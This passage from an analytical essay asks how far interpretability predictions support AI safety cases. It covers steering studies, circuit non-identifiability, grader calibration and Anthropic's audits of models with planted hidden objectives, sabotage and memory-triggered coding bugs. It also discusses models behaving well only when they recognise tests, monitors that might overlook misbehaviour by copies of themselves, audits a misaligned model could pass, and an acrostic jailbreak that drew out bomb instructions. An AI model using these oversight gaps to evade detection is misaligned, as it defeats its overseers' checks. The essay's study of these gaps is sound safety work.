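Those 23 successful predictions were not equally risky. For Gemma, steering had to reverse only 5 percent of the signs to pass, and it reversed 27 percent. For Qwen and Llama, it only had to weaken the preference for the written sign, with a stronger effect at higher doses and almost none from the control. The Llama prediction was also exploratory, because the researchers added that experiment later. For Phi-4, the researchers correctly predicted that steering would almost always fail to reverse the sign. A poorly designed intervention would fail too, but this one considerably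 weakened Phi-4's preference for the wrong sign, which was too strong to reverse.

Four of the misses involved Gemma. The researchers had registered layers 55 and 58, but in the new data layers 58 and 60 seemed to matter more. They scored the registered layers anyway and attributed the misses to that choice. Mayo allows such explanations if they pass severe tests themselves. Her example is the 1919 eclipse expedition, when astronomers rejected one set of measurements because the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Hudson questions whether they had good enough grounds. The data that suggested Gemma's new layers cannot also confirm them. The explanation also does not fit every miss. One failed prediction was that the push toward the wrong sign would peak at layer 55 or later in at least half of the errors, and a later cutoff would have made that harder to satisfy.

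All 29 predictions were about a model's internals or the effects of altering them. None was about which problems an unaltered model would get wrong, so even if all 29 had come true, they would not have tested whether the finding is useful for forecasting behavior.

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, registered predictions about the behavior of unaltered models, but based most of them on training data. They trained small language models that learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she" and then, when trained on web text, went back to "he". The researchers predicted which grammatical rules a model would keep from how often the training text supported each rule. Across the project, 22 predictions passed, 12 failed, and 8 could not be scored because a preliminary check had failed. Readers can see from this record, for example, that the researchers were much better at predicting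 which rules would survive than at predicting how much support a rule needs.

One of their successful predictions seems to connect a mechanism with behavior. They tracked a margin between the rule and the competing habit, and predicted that it would cross zero as the behavior collapsed. In both runs with a valid measurement, the two events occurred within 100 training steps of each other. However, the margin is

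log P("she") − log P("he"),

averaged over a set of prompts. A model with a negative margin already prefers "he" in its output, and the behavioral test also compares "she" with "he". The two used different prompts, but the prediction would probably have come true whatever mechanism produced the preference.

Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* uses a stronger design. It used a proposed mechanism in small recurrent networks, an older type that processes its input one step at a time, to make preregistered predictions about 300 networks that played no part in forming the hypothesis. The predictions reached an AUROC of 0.97. Bugaud also reports that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their preregistered thresholds, so readers can take into account how many were tried. Even the best of 15 useless hypotheses would almost never score that high on 300 new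 networks.

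## Correct predictions from mistaken accounts of the mechanism

Even if the model does simplify its tax advice, and nobody without access to its internals expected it to, the team's "beginner" feature could still be a detector of short, badly punctuated messages. Premise 3 of the argument from novel prediction requires the success to be evidence for the mechanism the finding describes, not just for something correlated with it. Philosophers have long argued about a similar inference in the history of science, because some false theories have made excellent predictions.

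### The no-miracles argument

Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least roughly true, including their claims about things nobody can observe. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam defended realism as "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". If there were no electrons, it would be hard to explain why so many predictions about them come true. Realists now rest this no-miracles argument mainly on novel predictions, since a theorist can adjust even a false theory to fit facts she already knows.

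Their opponents reply with counterexamples. Ptolemy's model wrongly put the Earth at the center and used a small circle to produce each planet's backward motion. It implies that Mars is closest to the Earth when it appears to move backward, so Mars should be brightest then, and it is. Ptolemy had set the sizes of the circles from the planets' positions, not from their brightness.

In 1596 Johannes Kepler proposed that a soul in the Sun pushed the planets around. By 1609 he had concluded that the Sun must rotate and sweep the planets along with it. Soon afterward, astronomers with telescopes watched spots move across the Sun, which showed that it does rotate, although nothing in it pushes the planets along their orbits.

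In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated the position of an unseen planet that would explain irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position. Le Verrier had started from Bode's law, a numerical rule about the spacing of planets that fails for Neptune. His final orbit put the planet 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, when the real figure is 30, and he estimated its mass at about twice the true value.

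### Credit for the parts that did the work

Selective realists, such as Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos, answer that a successful prediction supports only the parts of a theory that the prediction needed. Fresnel believed that light waves travel through an ether, which does not exist. But deriving the white spot requires only waves that reinforce and cancel each other, so the spot supports the waves and not the ether. Le Verrier used Newton's law of gravitation to work out the direction of Neptune's pull on Uranus, which led him to the planet, and his errors about its distance and mass largely canceled out. Ptolemy's small circle for Mars reproduces the effect of the Earth's orbit, so his model correctly gives the relative changes in distance between the two planets, even though it wrongly has Mars circling the Earth.

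Kepler's case is harder for selective realists, because he needed the false idea of a driving force to conclude that the Sun rotates. They can reply that this prediction was not very risky, since a guess about whether the Sun rotates could easily have been right, unlike a guess at Neptune's position to within a degree.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford objects more generally that realists usually identify the parts of an old theory responsible for its successes by looking at which parts later scientists kept, so it is no surprise that those parts turn out to be true. Scientists at the time could not have identified them this way. Le Verrier applied the reasoning that had led him to Neptune to Mercury's orbit, and predicted another planet close to the Sun, which does not exist. The error was in Newton's law of gravitation, the part of the theory that deserved credit for the Neptune prediction.

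An interpretability team could retreat in the same way. If the "beginner" feature turns out to detect careless writing, the team could say that its prediction really depended on the broader claim that the model tracks something about the user. That may be true, but the team derived its prediction from the more specific claim that the feature detects beginners. Interpretability researchers do have an advantage over historians because they can remove the part in question and see what happens to the behavior.

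### Forecasting which rule a model has learned

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, did this with 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each one learned to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Let o(j) and c(j) be the number of opening and closing parentheses in the first j positions of a string of length n. The counting rule accepts a string if

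o(n) = c(n).

The nesting rule also requires that no parenthesis close before it opens:

o(j) ≥ c(j) for every position j.

Every string in the training data satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could get all of them right by following either rule. All 270 models reached at least 99 percent accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The team then tested the models on 1,000 strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not properly nested. A model that counts parentheses should accept all of these strings, and a model that checks the nesting should reject them.

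Sixty-six models accepted every unfamiliar string, 28 rejected at least 90 percent of them, and another 18 accepted those that began with an opening parenthesis and rejected the rest. These 18 could not have been using that rule on familiar strings, because it would have produced many errors there. Even a correct account of how they handled familiar strings would therefore not have predicted how they handled unfamiliar ones.

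To predict which rule a model would follow, the team looked only at how its attention heads responded to familiar strings. In some models, a head at the end of the string separated violations, the positions where c(j) exceeds o(j), from the other positions. The team counted a head as hierarchical if it did this on at least 80 percent of the strings that contained both kinds of position. Since the nesting rule depends on violations, they expected models with a hierarchical head to follow it.

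This was a good forecast. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. But only 68 percent of the models that rejected more than half had such a head, so its presence did not identify all of them. None of the one-layer models had such a head or learned the nesting rule.

Li and colleagues also tested forecasts on held-out models, using AUROC (0.5 is chance). The table compares the hierarchical head with two other sources of information.

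| Information used for the forecast | Random held-out models | Models trained with unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings were the number of layers, the number of heads and the strength of weight decay, which penalizes large weights. When the held-out models were chosen at random, these settings predicted the rule better than the presence of the head did. The internals became more useful when the team held out every model with a particular combination of depth and weight decay. There was then no record of how such models behave, and predictions from the settings were barely better than guessing.

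The middle row matters more for premise 3. The five statistics described features such as where a head's attention was centered and how much of it fell on the last tenth of the string. They did not refer to violations, yet they forecast the rule slightly better than the hierarchical head did. The head's success therefore gives little reason to believe that these models apply the nesting rule by tracking violations.

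### Removing the attention patterns

The team next forced every head to spread its attention evenly over the earlier tokens, which removed any tracking of violations but left the rest of the model in place. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percent on average.

On unfamiliar strings, the effect of flattening attention depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads attend more to violations. When the team flattened attention in models with these heads, the models followed the nesting rule less, as expected if the heads help to apply it. Sign-matching heads attend to violations if the last position is a violation, and to the other positions if it isn't. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule *more* after their attention was flattened. The two types of head were about equally good signs that a model follows the nesting rule, but sign-matching heads apparently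 made models follow it less. The results were similar when the team changed one head at a time or replaced each head's attention with its average pattern.

This result is less paradoxical because the team sorted the heads for the comparison by their behavior on unfamiliar strings, whereas the forecast used their behavior on familiar ones. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings favored violations on unfamiliar ones. When the team instead sorted the heads by their behavior on familiar strings, flattening attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. The experiment therefore shows that a pattern can accompany a rule and suppress it, but not that the signal used in the forecast usually does so.

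Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are side effects of learning the nesting rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They compare their method to genetics studies that link red hair to the effects of painkillers. Hair color can help a doctor predict how a patient will respond to a painkiller, but dyeing the hair would not change the response.

They found a weaker version of the same pattern in 79 language models that turn statements into questions. For "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a model should write "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In the training sentences, these were always the same word. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't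 sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

The team looked for heads in the first three layers that attend strongly to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76 percent favored the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences, and they made up 85 percent of all the models that did. These percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 models, or 67 percent, favored the rule, so the rate among models with such a head was only 9 percentage points higher than the rate among all models. Changing these heads' attention altered the models' use of the rule by less than one percentage point on average.

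The team's label for these heads, "Main Auxiliary-Detecting", is also uncertain. In every familiar sentence the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would have qualified too. Because the prediction can succeed under either reading, its success does not show which is right.

Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist, meaning that they use hierarchical structure to make predictions without insisting that the model contains a matching mechanism. A developer who only wants to know which models will reject "))((" can reasonably take this position, but it means giving up premise 3.

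### Features with a causal role

Huang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. When they predicted whether a model would answer correctly on altered inputs, features that help cause the answers worked better than other features. In the task about prices, earlier research suggests that the model checks whether a price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, then combines the results. Huang and colleagues locate an intermediate result by searching for a part of the activations that, when copied from one question to another, changes the answer as this algorithm implies.

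Their main method, counterfactual simulation, is the one that inserts a new question's intermediate result into questions the model has already answered correctly. Let V be the intermediate result, B everything else about the input, and Y the answer. The method estimates

P(Y | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)],

which is the probability of the answer given the intermediate result, averaged over many different backgrounds.

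Their other method, value probing, is cheaper because it doesn't require running the model on many altered questions. The researchers train a simple classifier on the located activations to distinguish the possible values of V, such as "above the lower limit" and "not above it". For a new question, the score is the probability of the most likely value:

score = max over i of P(V = vᵢ | activations).

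A low score means the activations lie close to the border between two values, which may be a sign that the model has not computed a definite value. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers.

The researchers compared these methods with the model's confidence and with ordinary probes trained to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. They placed the probes where they had located an intermediate result, at the last token of the prompt, or at background locations with no known role in the task. The table gives AUROC scores for five of the ten altered settings and includes only the best of four confidence measures.

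| Method | Prices, new currency format | Names, new language | Facts, new examples in the prompt | Multiple choice, added distractor | Instructions, longer output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.856 | 0.997 | 0.931 | 0.810 | 0.860 |
| Value probing | 0.777 | 0.611 | 0.652 | 0.774 | 0.846 |
| Probe at intermediate result | 0.693 | 0.806 | 0.917 | 0.694 | 0.828 |
| Probe at last token | 0.627 | 0.607 | 0.858 | 0.694 | 0.830 |
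| Probe at background locations | 0.556 | 0.541 | 0.837 | 0.698 | 0.656 |
| Model's confidence | 0.631 | 0.767 | 0.739 | 0.770 | 0.931 |

Counterfactual simulation was the strongest method overall, while value probing was erratic. The three rows of probes are the best evidence about causal role because they use the same technique in different places. The probe at the intermediate result beat the one at background locations in four of these five settings. On familiar questions, it did so in all five tasks (for example, 0.955 to 0.595 for prices). Many signals predicted correct answers on familiar inputs, but very few still did so after the inputs changed, and those few tended to be ones that affect the answer.

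However, a causal role did not guarantee good predictions. In some early layers, copying the located activations reliably changed the answer, but the same activations were poor predictors of whether an answer would be correct. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these early results easily even when its final answer is wrong.

The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. Huang and colleagues compare inputs to a single model. If a signal has no role in producing the answer, a new currency format can change the answer without changing the signal, or the reverse. Li and colleagues compare many models. Whatever leads a model to learn the nesting rule may also tend to give it a hierarchical head, so the head can be used to predict which models learned the rule even if it doesn't help apply it. Together, the studies show that a causal role is neither necessary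 nor sufficient for a signal to predict behavior well. Within one model, though, signals with a causal role seem more likely to keep predicting behavior correctly on unfamiliar inputs.

### When several circuits fit the evidence

Even when researchers find a part of the model that affects the answer, they may be wrong about what it does. This problem is called non-identifiability. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one compatible with the available evidence.

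*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1, and copies it to two internal nodes, A and B. It outputs 1 if either node is 1, so its output always equals X. One researcher says the network works through A, and another says it works through B. Either node alone would produce every output, so no prediction about the network's behavior can decide between the two explanations. Preferring the simpler one doesn't help, because they are equally simple. The researchers could test them by setting B to 1 while X is 0. The network then outputs 1, although the explanation that mentions only A implies 0. Setting A to 1 refutes the other explanation in the same way, so the network uses both nodes. In a real model, though, researchers usually don't know which intervention would separate the candidate explanations.

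Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits within it that reproduced its behavior perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations as a combination of logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

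They also chose two algorithms first and then searched for neurons that implement them. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm, and all 159 passed a test that intervenes on the neurons and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm implies. Incompatible accounts can therefore match the results of a whole set of interventions as well as the network's behavior. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks.

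Large language models differ greatly from these networks, and many of the alternatives may be variations on one explanation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used an automated method to find circuits for copying a token from earlier in a sequence, and varied how common the tokens were in the training data. The resulting 75 circuits looked different for common and rare tokens, but the connections found for one frequency range generally helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of their performance.

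The team also checked that its methods could detect a real difference. In six small models trained to use separate components for two rules, the methods correctly identified two mechanisms. The differences among the 75 circuits therefore seem to reflect which redundant connections the search selected. This result does not extend to every set of alternative circuits, since *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested its own circuits and found that they were not functionally interchangeable.

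Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined how much can be concluded from a popular kind of demonstration, in which removing a small group of neurons changes a model's answer. In one example, the interpretability company Goodfire gave the model Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King*, which it answered with "Scar". After Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz used groups of 12 neurons in smaller models, which made it possible to test all 4,096 subsets of each group.

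In an experiment by Yavuz, a model chose between two possible capitals of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the correct answer by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also mattered on new questions. They apparently supplied a constant signal that the model needs and carried no detectable information about any particular capital. Their values were nearly the same on every question, and replacing them with values from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. Without this replacement test, the earlier results could easily have been taken as evidence that the neurons store facts about capitals.

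A second experiment tested three models on two-step questions like the *Lion King* riddle. Copying 12 neurons' activations from a question about the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce the switch. Someone who had found only one subset could have predicted the switch correctly and still been wrong to call that subset the only mechanism.

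Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good enough if it allows people to predict and control a model, even if other explanations do equally well. Physicists similarly accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same observations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that interpretations depend on the chosen level of detail, so a circuit can have several correct ones. For example, "the model adds the numbers" and "the model computes the last digit and the rough size separately" can both be true. Several explanations cast doubt on Premise 3 only when they conflict and the prediction would have come true under each of them.

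### Forecasts, causes and mechanisms

When the tax prediction comes true, the team might conclude that the feature is useful for predicting simpler answers, that some cause of those answers lies in or near the feature, or that the model simplifies because it represents the user as a beginner. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), warn against treating evidence for one such claim as evidence for a stronger one. In their example, if activations correlate with refusals, researchers can infer refusal from them. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the activations affect refusals under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the researchers have found the mechanism for refusals, or that the mechanism will respond in the same way to a new attempt to get around the model's restrictions.

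To show that the feature is useful for forecasting, the team needs to make more forecasts on new kinds of conversation, count all the failures, and compare the results with forecasts by someone who cannot see the internals. Activation-reading tools failed that comparison in the CHIVE tests, and the hierarchical heads passed it only for models with unfamiliar training settings. The team does not need to show that the feature causes anything, because a persona feature could give developers a useful warning of misbehavior without contributing to it.

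Testing the claim that a cause lies in or near the feature requires an intervention. Setting the feature to zero is not enough, as Yavuz's neurons for capitals show. The team should also replace the feature's value with its value from an expert's message, and check that the answer becomes more technical while the same change to random features does nothing. It should run this test on tax questions, where the prediction succeeded, as well as on the programming questions that suggested the label. In the experiments on parentheses, the effects of flattening attention on familiar strings had a correlation of only 0.24 with the effects on unfamiliar strings. A failed intervention would not rule out a cause in or near the feature, because other parts of the model can sometimes take over from a disabled part.

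All of these tests could also succeed if the feature detected careless writing and the model simplified its answers in response. To support the claim that the model represents the user as a beginner, the team needs cases in which the two explanations imply different answers. It could write a long, carefully punctuated message that confuses a tax credit with a deduction, and a short, sloppy one that uses every term as an accountant would. If the model simplifies only its answer to the first, and does so because of the feature, careless writing is no longer a plausible explanation. The team must also state whether it is claiming that these particular neurons are necessary or only that the model adjusts its answers to the user's expertise. Finding another set of neurons that does the same job would refute the first claim but not the second.

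This procedure can rule out only explanations somebody has thought of. For example, the feature might respond to confusion about the topic, in which case an expert who has mixed up two terms would activate it as strongly as a beginner would. To distinguish confusion from inexperience, the team would need a message from someone who is plainly an accountant but mixes up two terms.

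## What a successful prediction adds to a safety case

Suppose the team has ruled out careless writing and confusion, and the model's tax advice looks simpler, as predicted. Premise 4 of the argument from novel prediction still requires the team to check the advice without relying on the "beginner" feature, for example by counting long sentences. Deception and malice are much harder to measure than sentence length, so researchers usually have another language model judge them, and they then need a reason to trust that model's judgments.

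The quality of this check matters a great deal if a developer wants to use the finding in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Even with better grading, the developer would still face a difficulty, because the claim in a safety case is usually that a model will not do something, while the successful predictions in this field are mostly that it will.

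### Who chooses the prompts and grades the answers

Researchers can use a finding to choose prompts without violating premise 4. For example, the team could ask only tax questions that activate the beginner feature, then count the sentences in the answers without using the feature. But these prompts can reveal only false alarms, where the feature is active and the model doesn't simplify its answer. A random sample of tax questions could also reveal misses, where the model simplifies its answer even though the feature is inactive.

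A model grader that shares most of its training with the model it grades may also share its blind spots. In the research on persona features, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o apply a written rubric to answers from fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o. The grader judged the text of the answers, not the activity of latent 10, so the check satisfies premise 4 in a narrow sense. But if GPT-4o has learned to treat some kind of harmful advice as normal, the fine-tuned copies may give that advice and the grader may approve it.

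For every model they called misaligned, Wang and colleagues read a sample of the high-scoring answers and confirmed that most were malicious. This guards against false alarms, but estimating how much malice the grader missed would require reading a sample of low-scoring answers too. The rubric was also deliberately narrow, and counted a wish for more power as misaligned only if the answer was malicious or promoted something illegal or unethical. That definition is defensible, but a score of 0 percent rules out less than the word "misalignment" suggests.

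A team that both studies the feature and runs the test can, even without being dishonest, adjust the rubric or the rule for discarding incoherent answers after seeing how the feature behaves. The remedy is to set the grading rules before the test and have graders apply them without seeing the feature's readings.

### The experimenters' regress

In the late 1960s the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves with large aluminum bars. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. To tell whose detectors worked, they needed to know whether there were waves to detect, which they could learn only from a working detector.

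The sociologist Harry Collins, who began studying these physicists in 1972, named this problem the experimenters' regress. As Franklin (1999) summarizes it in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, a correct outcome is one that a good apparatus produces, and a good apparatus is one that produces the correct outcome. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2016) recalls arguing that repeating the experiments was not enough by itself.

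Weber's critics calibrated the bars by sending in electrostatic pulses of known strength, and Weber's method of analysis picked up the pulses less well than theirs did. This shows that his method was worse at detecting gravitational waves only if the waves affect a bar in much the same way as the pulses do. Collins remarks on his Cardiff University page that Weber could have defended his results for longer by refusing to accept the electrostatic calibration.

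In *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, Perovic (2017) reports that Collins concludes that only an agreement from outside the experimental procedure can end the regress. Allan Franklin replies that calibration is a reasonable way to validate results independently of how anyone interprets them. Calibrating a detector with a substitute signal cannot guarantee that it works, but it can give physicists good reasons to trust one detector over another.

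The same regress applies to the GPT-4o grader. A good grader flags misaligned answers, but in most of the experiments an answer counts as misaligned because the grader flagged it. To calibrate the grader in Franklin's way, people could collect answers that everyone agrees are misaligned or not, include some that are subtly malicious, and measure how many it flags. Collins could object that malicious answers written by people may not resemble those of a misaligned model. People could address much of that objection by reading a random sample of the model's real answers that the grader didn't flag.

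Anthropic describes something close to this in its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It says its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts that Claude models had scored in key settings. They chose a substantial minority of these at random or by other methods that did not depend on the scores, and they noticed few cases where the models had missed something important. They also tested whether a Claude model acting as a monitor would overlook bad behavior by another copy of itself. It did not appear to, but that result relies mostly on grading by another Claude model.

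With a test set, the regress appears when the test and the feature disagree. This happened to Wang and colleagues with the models trained on flawed human-written text and with the model that cheated on coding tests. Both times they trusted the feature, latent 10, over the 44 test questions, though they also had other evidence. Without such evidence, researchers who always trust the feature would never find a result that counts against it.

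### When a second leg of evidence helps

Engineers who build safety-critical systems often support a claim with two separate arguments, or legs, so that the claim can still stand if one leg is unsound. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood) compares this to building a machine with two different components for the same job. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) works out mathematically how much the extra leg helps.

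Littlewood and Wright considered the claim that a software-based safety system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it has to act. One argument, or leg, for this claim is a long series of tests without a failure. This leg depends on the oracle, which, like a grader, decides whether each output was correct. The other leg is a formal verification that the program meets its specification, but this gives the claim little support if the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright measured each argument by the doubt it leaves, meaning the probability that the claim is false despite the evidence.

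In one of their examples, verification and testing each left a doubt of 0.12 when used alone, and together they left 0.045. That is a large improvement, but multiplying the two doubts would have given 0.014. The example was also favorable, because its starting probabilities made a faulty oracle less likely if the specification was wrong (29 percent) than if it was right (62 percent). In another example, a wrong specification raised the chance of a faulty oracle from 12.5 to 50 percent. Verification alone then left a doubt of 0.12, testing alone left 0.074, and both together left 0.062.

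Those two examples also differ in other ways, but a third isolates the effect of shared doubts. It assumes a 20 percent chance that the specification is wrong and 4,602 tests without a failure. The remaining doubt is 0.00022 if the oracle is sound whenever the specification is wrong, and 0.098 if it is faulty whenever the specification is wrong. By the same formulas, the verification alone would leave a doubt of 0.098, so the tests add nothing in the second case.

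Good results can lower confidence. Under one set of assumptions, 17,921 tests without a failure reduced the probability of the claim from 0.996 to 0.668, because a faulty oracle (the means of judging whether each test passed) would also produce a perfect record. The probability that the oracle was faulty rose from under 1 percent to 47 percent. Under another set, the tests alone gave 0.9996 confidence, and a successful verification then lowered it to 0.967. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts would hold beliefs like these, and some of the numbers look contrived. Still, a developer whose grader finds nothing wrong in thousands of difficult conversations has good reason to test the grader.

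The same reasoning applies to a model with two audits, one of its behavior and one of its internals. Suppose a developer sees a 10 percent chance that the model has some dangerous tendency. The behavioral audit would miss it 30 percent of the time, the internal audit would miss it 40 percent of the time, and neither raises false alarms. After a clean behavioral audit, the probability of the tendency is

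(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 0.032.

If the audits miss things independently, both will miss the tendency with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. When both are clean, the probability becomes

(0.1 × 0.12) / (0.1 × 0.12 + 0.9) ≈ 0.013.

Now suppose both audits use the same prompts, and that 20 percent of dangerous tendencies never become active on those prompts. Both audits will miss all of these. To keep the overall miss rates at 30 and 40 percent, let the audits independently miss 12.5 and 25 percent of the remaining tendencies. The chance that both miss is then

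0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 × 0.25 = 0.225,

and the probability after two clean audits is

(0.1 × 0.225) / (0.1 × 0.225 + 0.9) ≈ 0.024.

The internal audit is as accurate as before, but it now lowers the risk from 3.2 to 2.4 percent instead of to 1.3 percent. The reduction depends on how often it misses a tendency that the behavioral audit has already missed, which is 40 percent of the time when the two audits are independent and 0.225 / 0.3 = 75 percent when they share prompts.

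A successful prediction can give some evidence about this rate. If an internal finding correctly indicates misbehavior that the usual tests missed, the two legs don't have all the same blind spots. Latent 10's activity in the model that cheated on coding tests is an example, although nobody announced the prediction beforehand. One such case shows that the rate is below 100 percent, but not whether it is closer to 40 or 75 percent.

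### Predicting that a behavior will not appear

Imagine a method that detects only one in ten dangerous tendencies but is always right when it detects one. Its published record would consist entirely of successful predictions. Yet if it found nothing in the model above, the probability of a dangerous tendency would fall only from 10 percent to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 0.091.

A record of successful predictions shows that a method's positive findings are trustworthy, but a safety case depends on its negative findings, which are trustworthy only if the method rarely misses a problem. For example, Lindsey and colleagues think there is a very significant likelihood that attribution graphs would miss an important computation, and that finding no problem would therefore justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

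Attribution graphs are poorly suited to explaining why a model did not do something, because researchers trace them backward from an output the model produced. In one case study, Lindsey and colleagues tricked Claude 3.5 Haiku into spelling "BOMB" from the first letters of other words, and it started to give bomb-making instructions before it refused. The graphs explained the words the model wrote but not why it failed to refuse sooner. To investigate that, the team had to search for weakly active refusal features and hypothesize what should have activated them.

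Researchers can sometimes use a finding to predict that a behavior will not occur on particular inputs. The graph for the square-root problem implied that a different hint would not change the answer, and the answer stayed the same. A safety case needs the same assurance for every input in the stated use, which testing alone can rarely provide. Under simple assumptions, Littlewood and Wright's 4,602 tests without a failure give 99 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about 4.6 million representative tests without a failure.

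In principle, a finding could provide stronger evidence than testing by showing that a model has no mechanism for the behavior. But to show this, researchers would have to account for everything in the model that could produce the behavior, and their current tools leave much of the computation unexplained.

### Detection rates on models with planted flaws

To estimate how much an audit misses, developers build models with known flaws, often called model organisms, and check whether auditors find the flaws. Sending pulses into Weber's bars tested those detectors in the same way. Anthropic describes several such exercises in its February report and in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview.

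| Model | Planted flaw | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | A hidden objective, with training to conceal it | 1 of 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Odd behaviors produced by instructions | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment from realistic variants of normal training | 4 of 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sabotage, without training to conceal it | 3 of 3 |
| Undisclosed | Coding flaws that depend on an external memory file | 0 of 1 |

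The samples are small. An audit that catches only 65 percent of flawed models would still catch all seven flawed Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 models about 5 percent of the time. The Sonnet 4 result is also less clear than it looks, because reviewers found concerning behavior, though less of it, in all four comparison models. Only the Haiku exercise involved extensive effort to make the flaw hard to discover.

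The audit failed on the most recent model, which introduces bugs into code only after people have used it in several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic takes this as consistent with its view that an audit may miss behavior that is rare or absent in the situations it samples. Its monitoring of models in use did detect the behavior, and its training monitors flagged the data that had produced it. In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes further and concludes that a misaligned model could pass all the evaluations with a fairly simple strategy if it arrived at one during training without being caught. The training monitors make that condition harder to meet, but a model that met it could still pass the audit.

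The exercises measure whole audits, several of which relied mainly on automated conversations with the model, so they don't show how much the internal evidence contributed. To measure that, a developer could give two groups of auditors the same set of models, some flawed and some not, and let only one group use internal tools. The most useful result would be the share of flaws that the group with internal tools found and the other group missed. This share separated the independent audits from the dependent ones in the example above.

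Collins's objection to calibration applies here too. The auditing games suggest that planted behaviors are unusually easy to find with internal tools, so these tools could miss a much larger share of the flaws that arise in ordinary training.

### Internal evidence in system cards and risk reports

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 says Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features as "practical tools" in its alignment assessment. According to the accompanying risk report, interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on open-ended investigation. Anthropic thinks it likely, though not certain, that they would have caught misaligned goals that were active in a broad variety of contexts, but does not think it likely that they would have caught misalignment that appears only in situations they did not study.

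The report also says that Anthropic does not understand its models' internal states well enough to judge definitively from them. It compares this to neuroscientists' inability, so far, to rule out that a person is lying. Its conclusion that the risk is very low but not negligible therefore also depends on other evidence, including how Anthropic trained the model, how the model behaved, what it could do, and what safeguards surrounded it.

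Anthropic comes closest to predicting behavior from an internal finding in its studies of whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. If Mythos Preview behaved well only because it recognized the tests, suppressing its internal representations of being tested should make it behave worse. When researchers suppressed them, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from a system prompt. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited.

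Anthropic counts this as some evidence against misalignment that appears only when a situation seems real. But it has no direct evidence that the suppression would expose such misalignment if it existed, and it did not use the method in its most realistic tests. This is the experimenters' regress again, since a small effect could mean that the model has no such misalignment or that the suppression did not work. Trying the suppression on a model built to misbehave only when it believes it is not being tested would help distinguish these explanations. Anthropic's main protection against this problem is its records of how its own staff used the model.

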